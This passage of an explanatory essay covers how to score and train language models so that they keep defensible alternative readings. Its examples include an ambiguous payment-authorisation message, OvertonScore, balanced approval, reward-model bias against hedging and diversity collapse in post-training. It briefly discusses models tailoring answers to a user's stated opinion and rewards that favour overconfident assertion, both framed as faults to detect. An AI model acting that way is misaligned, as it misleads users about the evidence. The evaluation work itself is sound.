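| Answer 1: only A | 1/3 | 1 | 0.4 |
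| Answer 2: A 60%, B 30%, C 10% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer 3: A, B, C and D equally | 1 | 3/4 | 0.4 |
| A, B and C equally | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| A 60%, B 40% | 2/3 | 1 | 0.1 |

Answer 3 is an example of *false balance*, which means presenting readings as equally supported when the evidence favours some over others. Coverage and validity distinguish it from the one-sided Answer 1, which has the same distance, but they don't detect false balance among defensible readings. The equal split over A, B and C scores perfectly on both, and only its distance of 0.27 reveals the problem. Distance, however, changes little when an answer omits a minority reading. The answer in the last row omits C but is only 0.1 from the shares.

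An answer can also get the overall split right but be wrong about who holds which reading. Suppose half the readers are payment clerks, 80 percent of whom favour A, and half are lawyers, 20 percent of whom favour A. An answer that swaps the two groups' percentages still gives the correct total of 50 percent for A, so its overall distance is zero. Wu and Bodhwani use the same arithmetic to argue for checking groups separately.

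Whoever grades a long answer has to decide what counts as including a reading. Restating A in different words shouldn't count as a second reading, and an answer that says "not authorised" may mean B or D. AI judges make mistakes in these decisions. In *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from arguments, models overestimated the number of viewpoints in a text and misclassified concessions. A sentence such as "although 'in principle' sounds like a reservation, legal named no open point" argues for A, but a judge could easily record it as support for B.

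Without percentages, an answer's weighting of the readings is even harder to judge. Word count would be a poor measure, because an unfamiliar reading often takes longer to explain. Reading C, for example, needs a few sentences on how "go ahead" could be only an opinion, while reading A needs hardly any. It is safer to score weight only when the question asks what share of readers would take each reading.

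None of the three figures measures the quality of the case for each reading. An answer could give B its full 30 percent and then say that "a pedant might object to the words 'in principle'". B's supporters would not recognise that as their argument. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) includes among its ideals that the model should be able to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support.

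### Do people feel represented?

The most direct way to apply that standard is to ask the people who hold each view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the term *Overton pluralism* to describe a model presenting the whole range of reasonable responses. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views acceptable in public debate. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a score for it.

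The OvertonScore is the average share of viewpoints that a model's answers cover. To measure it, researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States and used 60 questions about politics and values. Each person wrote a short answer to three of the questions, rated how well eight models' answers represented their view, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully), and voted on other participants' statements. An algorithm grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model's answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4.

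The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Their combined score, which counts a viewpoint as covered if any of them covered it, was only 0.69.

A second version weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. On gun control, for example, the algorithm found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, for an unweighted score of 2/6 = 0.33. About two-thirds of participants held those two viewpoints, so its weighted score was 0.66. The other seven models covered none.

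The unweighted score can be misleading when very few people hold some of the viewpoints. On a question about gay conversion therapy, the algorithm found 13 viewpoints, and three models covered only two of them, for a score of 0.15. But 82 percent of the participants held those two viewpoints. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' figures imply that 61 people answered this question and that each of the other 11 viewpoints belonged to a single person.

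The score also doesn't check whether a viewpoint is valid. Any group of people who vote alike counts as a viewpoint, whether or not the evidence supports it. If students answered the question about Othello, those who hear jealousy in "excellent wretch" would form a group, and an answer that corrected them would lose coverage. For interpretive questions, an evaluator could keep the rating task but replace the algorithm's groups with supporters of each reading in the reference set. Three people who favour reading B would then judge whether the answer presents it as they would.

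Human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them on the 15 political questions. Its ranking of the models closely matched the human one, with a correlation of 0.88. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.66 points on average, hardly better than the 0.70 from averaging the same person's ratings of the other seven answers. Gemini's predictions also raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 0.23 to 0.33, which would move it from seventh place to second.

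### Approval from both sides

Covering more viewpoints can make an answer longer and annoy people who already felt represented. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, criticise the OvertonScore for ignoring this and propose a different target. They first discard every answer for which there is an alternative that one side approves of more and the other side approves of no less. Of the remaining answers, the most neutral is the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

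They tested this on 20 divisive US issues, with 200 prompts based on Reddit posts and 1,600 AI answers. Each of 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues, read one answer on each, and rated it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. These are some of the averages:

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
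| GPT arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT's default answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok's default answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT's balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. It was the most neutral answer on 60 percent of the issues. Each side liked it only 0.06 less than an answer favoring that side. The two sides' approval of Grok's default answer was just as even, but lower, so equal approval alone isn't much of an achievement.

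The average doesn't show some large drops in approval. When the answer included the other side, conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14 percent on moving police funding to social services. Participants rarely disliked balanced answers, but those who did complained more often of false balance. One wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

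That complaint isn't good evidence of false balance, because someone who is sure of their own side will see it in any fair summary. Whether the balance is false depends on the evidence, which partisans judge poorly. Approval from both sides can also mislead, since both may like an answer that repeats an error they share. Stray and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, over questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect opposing readers to discourage factual errors as well, but leave that for later work.

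The payment question mixes facts with judgement, so ratings from supporters of A and B could only supplement the reference set. Both groups could rate an answer after a grader had checked its facts. If only A's supporters approve, the evaluator should check whether the answer misstated B or merely rejected it, because a fair answer that favours one reading will usually please that reading's supporters more.

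### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's method compares a model's answers to two opposite requests, such as arguing for and against the same policy. Its test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 US political topics. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assesses whether one answer is better or the two are about equally helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the judge gives more than 50 percent probability to "about equal".

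In November 2025, the scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Anthropic's later *election safeguards update* reports 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models now score so close to the top that the test no longer distinguishes them well.

Judges also differ in what they accept as equal. In a check on 250 prompts, Anthropic found by hand inspection that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, while Claude marked those pairs as uneven. The two judges agreed on 92 percent of pairs, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.55 because most pairs are even-handed.

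Paired prompts test whether a model can argue equally well for either side, which coverage doesn't measure. They don't test whether a single answer is balanced. A model that wrote a one-sided essay on request for each party could score 100 percent. For the payment messages, an evaluator could ask for the best case for A and the best case for B, and have supporters of each reading compare them. The test should also include a request to argue for D as a control. If the case for D is as strong as the others, the model has probably invented evidence, and its even-handedness has little value.

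### A scale that rewards hedging

Anthropic also reports how often models acknowledge opposing perspectives: 46 percent for Opus 4.1, 35 for Sonnet 4.5, 34 for Grok 4 and 31 for Llama 4. In its blog post, Anthropic treats a higher figure as a sign that a model considers counterarguments more often. A higher figure is less clearly desirable given the underlying scale in Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, which runs from 1, a clear and direct argument, to 5, a response so hedged that its position is hard to make out. Scores of 4 and 5 count as acknowledging opposing perspectives.

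The scale therefore groups counterarguments, statements of uncertainty and general caveats at the opposite end from clarity. This doesn't work for Answer 4, which states the best evidence against B, explains why B still holds, and reaches a firm conclusion. A judge would have to score it low for being clear or high for engaging with the other side. An answer that calls the matter complex and concludes nothing would get a 5 without containing any counterarguments.

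Many of the prompts also ask for a persuasive essay, where a user wants a clear argument. Anthropic calls even-handedness its main measure and doesn't say that every response should score 4 or 5, so the scale may do little harm as a description of how models write. It would be a bad training target, because hedging is the easiest way to raise the score. Anthropic has since reported that Opus 4.8 acknowledges opposing perspectives substantially more often than Opus 4.7 in political discussions. If that result comes from the same scale, it could reflect better counterarguments, more hedging or both.

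A better scale would separately score whether the answer states a rival reading, whether it gives the best reason for that reading, and whether the answer's own position is still clear.

### Are several readings useful to a reader?

All of these measures assume that people benefit from seeing more than one view. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) tested a version of that assumption with poems. They randomly assigned 400 US crowdworkers to read three poems with no AI interpretation (141 people), with one (115), or with three (144). Readers in the last group saw one interpretation and had to click to see the others.

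For each poem, participants picked out a striking word or phrase, a line that revealed the poet's voice, and an element of style, and explained what each contributed. Two trained graders scored the explanations from 1 to 5. Participants rated their enjoyment, how much the poem resonated with them, and their confidence in interpreting it, each on a seven-point scale.

Compared with no AI, one interpretation raised explanation quality by 0.87 points and three raised it by 0.59. One interpretation also increased enjoyment (with 2.6 times the odds of a higher rating), resonance and confidence. Three interpretations had no clear effect on any of these ratings overall, but they lowered confidence among people who had taken a college humanities course.

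The higher scores don't prove that people understood the poems better. GPT-4o had written the interpretations by doing the same three tasks, so participants could borrow its answers, and those whose wording overlapped more with the AI's had scores closer to the AI's. People with three interpretations looked only at the one already on the screen in 42 percent of cases. Some felt they were competing with the AI. One participant avoided reading the other interpretations to make sure they had no influence.

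The main limitation for grading is that a reader could accept all three interpretations, since each covered different features of the poem. Nobody had to choose between them, and no text explained how they were related or which had more support. The experiment is evidence against presenting several complete interpretations and leaving people to sort them out. It doesn't show whether an auditor would do better with Answer 2, which sets out three incompatible readings in one text and reports how many readers favour each.

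### Commit or present the field?

Some people think a good analysis should argue for the best reading, and others think it should present the defensible readings and let the reader choose. The case for choosing one reading is that weighing the evidence is most of the work, and an answer that only lists the readings leaves that work to someone who may be less able to do it. A stated conclusion is also easier to criticise than a survey. In favour of presenting several readings, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* warns that models often give confident but inconsistent advice, which affects users' judgements, and argues that seeing several views encourages people to deliberate. How much weight each argument deserves depends on the purpose of the answer.

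Advice usually calls for a recommendation, but the best action may not be the one the best reading suggests. An auditor who thinks A is more likely might still reopen the payment if an inquiry would take little effort and missing an unauthorised payment would be serious. An answer that mentioned only A would leave out the reason for reopening it. The adviser should therefore say which reading is best supported, how strong the main rival is, and what the auditor could do about it, such as asking legal what "in principle" meant.

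Students who are learning to interpret get less from a finished verdict, but they need to see how someone uses evidence to argue for a reading. The poetry results weakly support starting beginners with one worked interpretation, since only the inexperienced readers enjoyed the poems more with it. A teacher could then introduce a rival interpretation and ask the class to defend it. This order is a guess, because the experiment didn't test it.

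The case for committing to one reading is clearest in adjudication, because one side has to win. A disciplinary board that found the payment 60 percent authorised would not have decided the case. Wu and Bodhwani likewise accept that reducing many preferences to one can be useful when a system must choose an action. But the board owes the losing side an explanation of why its argument failed, and a later board can correct a mistake only if the decision records that argument.

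The case for presenting a range of views is strongest in public controversies over values, because a widely used model that promotes its own view could influence a great many people at once, and no panel can establish which values are correct. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* counts omitting perspectives as bias where several are legitimate, unless the user asked for one side. Stray and colleagues' results suggest that most users would lose little by getting balanced answers. But if the evidence settles a factual claim within the controversy, the answer should state that plainly, even when one side objects.

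In three of these four cases, a good answer both takes a position and treats rival readings fairly. Answer 4 shows that this is possible. The two goals seem to conflict partly because some scales put them at opposite ends.

### Separate scores for commitment and fairness

A grader can keep them apart with two scores from 0 to 1. The rule below is a proposal that nobody has tested.

An answer gets half a point for *Commitment* if it states a preferred reading with a reason from the evidence. It gets the other half if it explains why that reading is better than its strongest rival, but it gets no credit for confidence alone.

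*Fair treatment* looks at each defensible reading other than the preferred one. The reading gets 0 if the answer leaves it out, 0.5 if the answer only mentions it, and 1 if the answer gives its best reason in a form that a supporter would accept. The grader averages these marks, weighted by the rivals' reader shares, and subtracts 0.5 for each indefensible reading that the answer treats as a live option, with a minimum of zero:

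fair treatment = max(0, (sum of share × mark) / (sum of shares) − 0.5 × indefensible readings)

Answer 4 favours B, so its rivals are A, held by 60 percent of readers, and C, held by 10 percent. It gives the best reason for A but mentions C without a reason, so its fair-treatment score is (0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5)/0.7, or 0.93. Answer 3 favours no reading, so all three defensible readings count as rivals. It mentions each without a reason, which would earn 0.5, but it scores 0 because it also includes D.

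| | Commitment | Fair treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Answer 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Answer 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer 4 | 1 | 0.93 |

Answer 2 gets only half the points for commitment because it never explains why A is better than B. Answer 4 loses no points under the rule for preferring a minority reading.

An evaluator who needs a single score can set the weights to suit its purpose, provided they are chosen before seeing the answers. With 70 percent of the weight on commitment, as might suit a disciplinary board, Answer 4 scores 0.98 and Answer 2 scores 0.65. With no weight on commitment, as for a question about public values, Answer 4 scores 0.93 and Answer 2 scores 1. The evaluator should make clear in the question whether the model is expected to commit to a reading.

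Fair treatment doesn't detect false balance. An answer that argued well for A, B and C and then called them equally likely would score 1, so the grader still has to check stated weights against the reader shares. It also helps to ask the question again with an added line in which the auditor says the payment was obviously authorised. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer views when given the user's beliefs. The evidence for B is the same in both versions, so a lower score for fair treatment in the second would suggest that the model is tailoring its answer to the auditor's opinion.

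## How training can favour one confident reading

A grader can score how fairly an answer treats reading B, but the score affects training only if it is part of the reward. Rewards built from gold labels or rater preferences usually leave it out, and they can push a model towards one confident reading in two ways. Rewarding answers for matching a single label favours the most common reading, and giving lower scores to answers that express doubt favours plain assertion, whichever reading the model chooses. Either effect can occur alone: one model might always choose A but say "probably", while another always sounds certain but varies between A and B across runs.

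### Paying for a match with one label

Suppose that whenever the model answers the payment question, one of the ten readers, drawn at random, sets the label. The answer earns one point if it gives the same reading and nothing otherwise. A model that always answers A earns 0.60 on average. A model that varies its answers in line with the reader shares earns

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46

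Answering B has a 30 percent chance of scoring a point, while answering A has a 60 percent chance. Training therefore makes B rarer and C rarer still, though nobody judged either of them wrong. If the majority vote sets the label, always answering A scores 1 and varying the answers scores 0.60, so the incentive to drop B and C is even stronger. Neither version gives credit for mentioning a second reading, but a Brier score on stated reader shares would favour the 60–30–10 split.

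The penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier self slows this process but doesn't reverse it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the best a model can do under such a penalty:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The number β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the model starts by answering in line with the reader shares, and a random reader sets the label, the average rewards for A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The formula then gives:

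| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| 5 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Rewards learned from comparisons behave in the same way. Suppose 55 percent of raters prefer a careful argument for A to an equally careful one for B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the argument for A then scores about 0.2 points higher. With β at 10, a model that started out giving the two arguments equally often would, after training, give the one for A 88 percent of the time, even though only 55 percent of raters prefer it.

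Even in factual work, training data often lists only one answer to a question that has several. *A²Search* (2025) searched automatically for alternative answers supported by evidence and found that 27.6 percent of the training questions in MuSiQue, a question-answering dataset, had more than one valid answer. MuSiQue lists only one for each, so a model gets no reward for finding another.

### Reward models on disputed answers

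A reward model could in principle reduce the pressure by giving nearly equal scores to answers that divide raters. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models do this, using the individual ratings behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on about 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, after the researchers excluded cases with only ties or slight preferences.

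One of their reward models was trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores on a five-point scale. When raters agreed, it scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average. When raters strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was still 1.34. Training on every rater's label instead of the combined one didn't solve the problem. Training a model against such rewards favours choosing a side nearly as strongly on disputed questions as on settled ones.

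In the researchers' sample, only 20 to 22 percent of these disagreements involved two answers based on different, valid readings of an unclear request. Those cases are the closest match to the payment question. Differences over answer length played a part in 38 to 44 percent of disagreements.

AI judges also tended to pick a winner where people disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that this could penalise a model for asking the user to clarify a request. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that the scores of reward models and AI judges matched human ratings poorly when raters disagreed about answers of similar quality. If the judges share a blind spot, as the 26 judges in the Thai bar study did, the reward may leave out a reading before training begins.

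### Training towards one side

Dierking and colleagues observed the process directly by training models on questions with two defensible answers and always favouring the same side. Each question describes an everyday decision and offers two actions, one for each end of a cultural value, such as putting the group first or putting the individual first. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards each end of each of the six values, and set aside some questions for testing, including every question about work and family.

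The main experiments used *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all test questions. The shift extended to work and family, and to answers the models wrote in their own words. It also appeared with reinforcement learning and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

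At first the models could also answer from either point of view when instructed, but with more training they increasingly gave the favoured answer whatever the instruction. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which of the two actions matched the requested view. Only a small share were refusals. The ability lasted longer in free writing, where some models could still argue for a side they no longer chose in the multiple-choice test.

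An auditor has reason to worry about this second effect. A model that answers A by default is still useful if it can write the best case for B when asked. But if it can no longer recognise an argument for B, it may respond to a request for the other side with another argument for A. Extra training on matching answers to points of view restored much of the lost ability and left the default answers mostly unchanged.

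The training signal in this experiment was unusually consistent, and the researchers say they did not design it to represent deployed models. Training data for interpretive questions would favour different sides on different documents, but it could still consistently favour one kind of reading, such as taking business phrases at face value. A model might learn that tendency in the same way. Testing this would require training on documents with known reference sets, which Dierking and colleagues did not do.

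### Where the variety disappears

Reinforcement learning is not the only stage that can remove alternatives. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. They collected 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average changes over 15 tasks, as percentages of the variety in the original model:

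| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, with reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The small losses from reinforcement learning are not evidence that it would preserve readings B and C, because Olmo's main reinforcement learning stage rewarded answers that could be checked rather than answers that matched a preferred interpretation. Even so, this stage removed 37 percent of the original variety from the Instruct version on one set of school mathematics problems.

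The larger losses during fine-tuning probably depend on the examples. A model that imitates many readers does best by giving A, B and C in proportion, because fine-tuning uses the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule. If every example comes from the same source, the model learns that source's preferences. The Think version learned from the output of only two models, and its variety fell by 78 percent on PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested topics. Instruct used a broader mix of sources and recovered some of the variety Think lost, although the two versions also differed in other ways.

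Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the removal of wrong answers from the narrowing of correct ones. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83 percent of the lost variety on a test of following instructions, but only 38 percent on one set of programming tasks. Similarly, a model that stops giving reading D, which claims that legal refused the payment, becomes less varied but better.

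Measuring similarity in meaning is also an imperfect substitute for counting readings. The Think model's answers on PRISM became much more alike by this measure, but on average they still contradicted one another. The researchers couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of views or confusion.

The evidence that models have become uniform on open-ended questions is also disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that single models repeat themselves and that different models converge on similar ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that it compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, so much of the similarity came from answering the same question. In the main example from *Artificial Hivemind*, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers reportedly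 fell into two groups. The reanalysis found one dominant image and many rarer ones. It does not settle whether the broader claim is true.

Any set of answers about the two payment messages will look similar, because every competent answer discusses "in principle". A developer should therefore compare the trained model with the same model before training, on the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased measured variety, so a different prompt may still produce a reading missing from a model's default answers. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be solved during training, but the only change they tried after training was to switch off the Think models' reasoning, which did not restore variety.

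### Graders that dislike hedging

A reward that treated A, B and C equally could still produce overconfident answers if it penalised expressions of doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for this bias, using multiple-choice questions from four collections covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They worded each answer both directly ("The answer is X") and with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X").

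The researchers started from an ideal ranking of four answers:

correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

The reward models mostly reversed the last two, scoring a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged one. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer higher only 0.7 percent of the time. The one exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63 percent of the time.

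Hedging also hurt correct answers. The researchers measured accuracy as how often a reward model scored the correct answer above a wrong one. When only the correct answer contained the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points:

| Reward model | Drop in accuracy | Drop after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
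| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, had the smallest drop partly because it did little better than chance even with direct answers.

The correction works on the list of numbers, called *activations*, that a reward model computes from an answer just before scoring it. Fein and colleagues averaged these numbers over hedged answers and over direct ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length one, is a direction p that represents hedging. For any new answer with activations h, they removed the part that lies along this direction:

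corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The reward model then scores what remains. A negative figure in the table means the corrected model did slightly better when the correct answer was hedged. After the correction, reward models still scored the direct wording higher where they had originally ranked the answers correctly. Where they had ranked them wrongly, they scored the hedged wording higher in 18 of the 20 combinations, so the correction did not simply reverse the bias. Accuracy on a general benchmark barely changed.

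A related test shows that this kind of correction can remove useful information. The researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct and incorrect answers, then measured the correlation between the label a reward model scored highest and whether the answer was correct. Removing the directions linked to these labels raised the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered it for Skywork-Llama-8B from 0.35 to 0.13. A weaker correction avoided most of this drop, so a developer would have to choose the strength separately for each reward model.

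### Plain wording and emphatic wording

Two studies from 2024 had already found a penalty for hedging, but neither found a preference for emphatic certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used the DeBERTa reward model to score the opening words of replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03 points, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The openings contained no answer, so the scores reflect only the wording.

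The researchers then examined the human preference data behind this reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02 percent of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47 percent of those they chose. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm 100% certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95 percent) than in chosen ones (2.72 percent). Raters apparently had a slight dislike of hedging and no preference for emphatic phrases.

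People treat even plain wording as a sign of certainty. In an experiment with trivia questions, Zhou and colleagues found that participants relied on answers with plain openings as often as on those with emphatic ones, nearly 90 percent of the time. A model that learns to write "The manager authorised the payment" can therefore mislead an auditor about as much as one that writes "The manager certainly authorised the payment".

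*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, which tests how phrases expressing certainty or uncertainty affect AI judges. Most of the five judges favoured plain wording, followed by emphatic wording and then hedged wording. When GPT-4o judged correct answers from GPT-4, it accepted 92.7 percent in plain wording, 91.2 percent with emphasis and 73.7 percent with a hedge. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0 percent in plain wording and 47.8 percent with a hedge. GPT-4-turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more of the hedged answers. Larger judges were generally less affected, and all five are now old, so current judges may be less biased.

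Tone barely affected human judges in the same study, who were 87.3 percent accurate on plain and emphatic answers and 87.0 percent accurate on hedged ones. They had a reference answer and only had to decide whether each response was correct. The raters who produced the preference data chose the response they liked better, which leaves more room for tone to matter. Asking raters to check specific claims might therefore reduce the part of the bias that comes from them, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

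### A bias the trained model did not learn

Training against a biased reward model doesn't always make a model more confident. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B, which had shown a drop of 27.1 points for hedged correct answers. After 600 steps, the model's average stated confidence on trivia questions had gone from 81 to 80 percent, and its accuracy was still 56 percent.

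Confidence rose only when the researchers added a penalty for long answers:

| | Before training | No length penalty | Strong length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 84% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 41% |

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that hedges add words, so a model under pressure to be brief drops them and gets the higher scores that reward models give to confident wording. They didn't test this explanation directly. The null result is also limited, because the training was short and the study measured stated percentages on factual questions, not the tone of longer answers. It still shows that a developer can't predict a trained model's confidence from the reward model's bias alone. The length penalty's effect is also a reason to recheck confidence after correcting another fault.

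### From stock hedges to reasoned doubt

The hedging experiments are only indirect evidence about interpretive answers, because their questions have one right answer. Their ideal ranking puts a direct correct answer first. If the panel labels A correct for the payment question, that ranking would put "The manager authorised the payment" above a version that explains the doubt about legal's reply. A reward model that matched this ranking perfectly could still train a model to leave out B.

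The hedges were also phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure", which a good rubric for interpretive answers wouldn't reward. A reward model that penalises this phrase might still give a high score to an answer that explains how "in principle" could mean that legal had details left to check, and might even score it higher for that detail. Or it might penalise that answer too, because words such as "could" and "may" appear in both kinds of answer. The experiments by Fein and colleagues and those behind EMBER can't show which happens.

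A developer could test for both mechanisms by having the reward model score six short answers of about the same length:

| | States the reading plainly | Adds "I'm not entirely sure" | Explains the doubt about "in principle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for A | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| Argues for B | B1 | B2 | B3 |

If A1 scores higher than B1 even though readers find the arguments equally good, the reward favours one reading. If A1 scores higher than A2, the reward penalises a stock hedge, but that penalty may do little harm. A lower score for A3 than for A1 would be more serious, because training would then discourage the explanation the auditor needs. The developer should average these differences over many contested questions, as when testing a judge with altered answers.

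The null result with Skywork-Llama-8B shows that even a penalty on A3 would not establish how a trained model behaves. None of the experiments described here counted the defensible readings in a model's answers about a document before and after training. A developer with a reference set can make this measurement during training.

### Warning signs during training

The developer needs a set of contested questions kept out of the training data, with a reference set for each, and some uncontested questions for comparison. At regular intervals, the model answers each question perhaps 20 times, and a grader records which readings each answer explains, which one it favours and how much confidence it states. These checks should start before fine-tuning, because Olmo's Think model had lost most of its variety before reinforcement learning began.

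An early sign is that answers include fewer defensible readings. If the average per answer on the payment question falls from 2.5 to 1.2, the model is leaving out B, C or both. The grader should count indefensible readings separately, so that the loss of D doesn't look like a problem. Counting different words would miss the change, because the Olmo models' vocabulary stayed as varied or became more varied while their answers converged in meaning.

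Another sign is that stated confidence rises without better evidence. The two payment messages stay the same throughout training, so they can't explain why a model moves from "60 percent of readers would favour A" to "90 percent". The first estimate may have been wrong, which the developer can check against the panel's answers. If the new figure is further from those answers and the arguments score no better on the rubric, training has probably rewarded confidence itself. The developer should plot confidence and accuracy on the same chart, because a small rise in confidence is easy to overlook on its own. In the experiment with the length penalty, confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15.

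The developer should also check whether repeated samples keep favouring the same reading. If the model favours each reading as often as readers do, two samples will agree 46 percent of the time. This figure approaches 100 percent as the model stops favouring the other readings. A model that still chose A with 60 percent probability would choose it ten times in a row only about 0.6 percent of the time.

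Repetition is harmless if each answer still explains the other readings, so it has to be read together with the first sign:

| Readings explained per answer | Favoured reading across samples | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Varies | Little has changed |
| Steady | Always A | The model has settled on A but still presents B and C |
| Falling | Varies | Single answers are becoming one-sided, but B still appears in some samples |
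| Falling | Always A | B and C are disappearing |

In the last case, the developer can ask the model for the best argument for B and have supporters of B grade it. A good argument means the model has changed its default but can still present B on request. If the model gives an argument for A again, or can't pick out the argument for B from a pair, it has lost some of its ability to work with B, and a different prompt may not restore it.

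## Designing rewards that keep defensible alternatives

Once training has removed reading B, a different prompt may not bring it back, so a developer who wants to keep B has to change the reward. The smallest change is to replace the gold label with a rubric that credits a good argument for any defensible reading. For a larger change, the developer can rebuild the reward model or ask the model for more than a single answer, such as a confidence level, a list of readings or a set of viewpoints.

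### Rubrics as the reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train models as well as test them. For each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, a language model wrote a rubric of seven or eight criteria on average, based on a reference answer. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 responses to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

The researchers compared two ways of turning the criteria into one reward. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion, and a program calculates the weighted share of criteria met. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a listed pitfall 0.9. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10.

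Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Compared with training on a judge's ratings without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and by 7 percent on a multiple-choice science test. A further experiment on 1,000 HealthBench prompts compared several sources for the reward:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
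|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Giving the AI a reference answer when it wrote the rubric raised the score by almost four points. For the payment question, a single reference answer would probably support A, so the developer should instead give the rubric writer the whole reference set, along with the panel's reasons for rejecting D. Leaving out model-written pitfalls made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this may be because models are poor at predicting the mistakes that matter.

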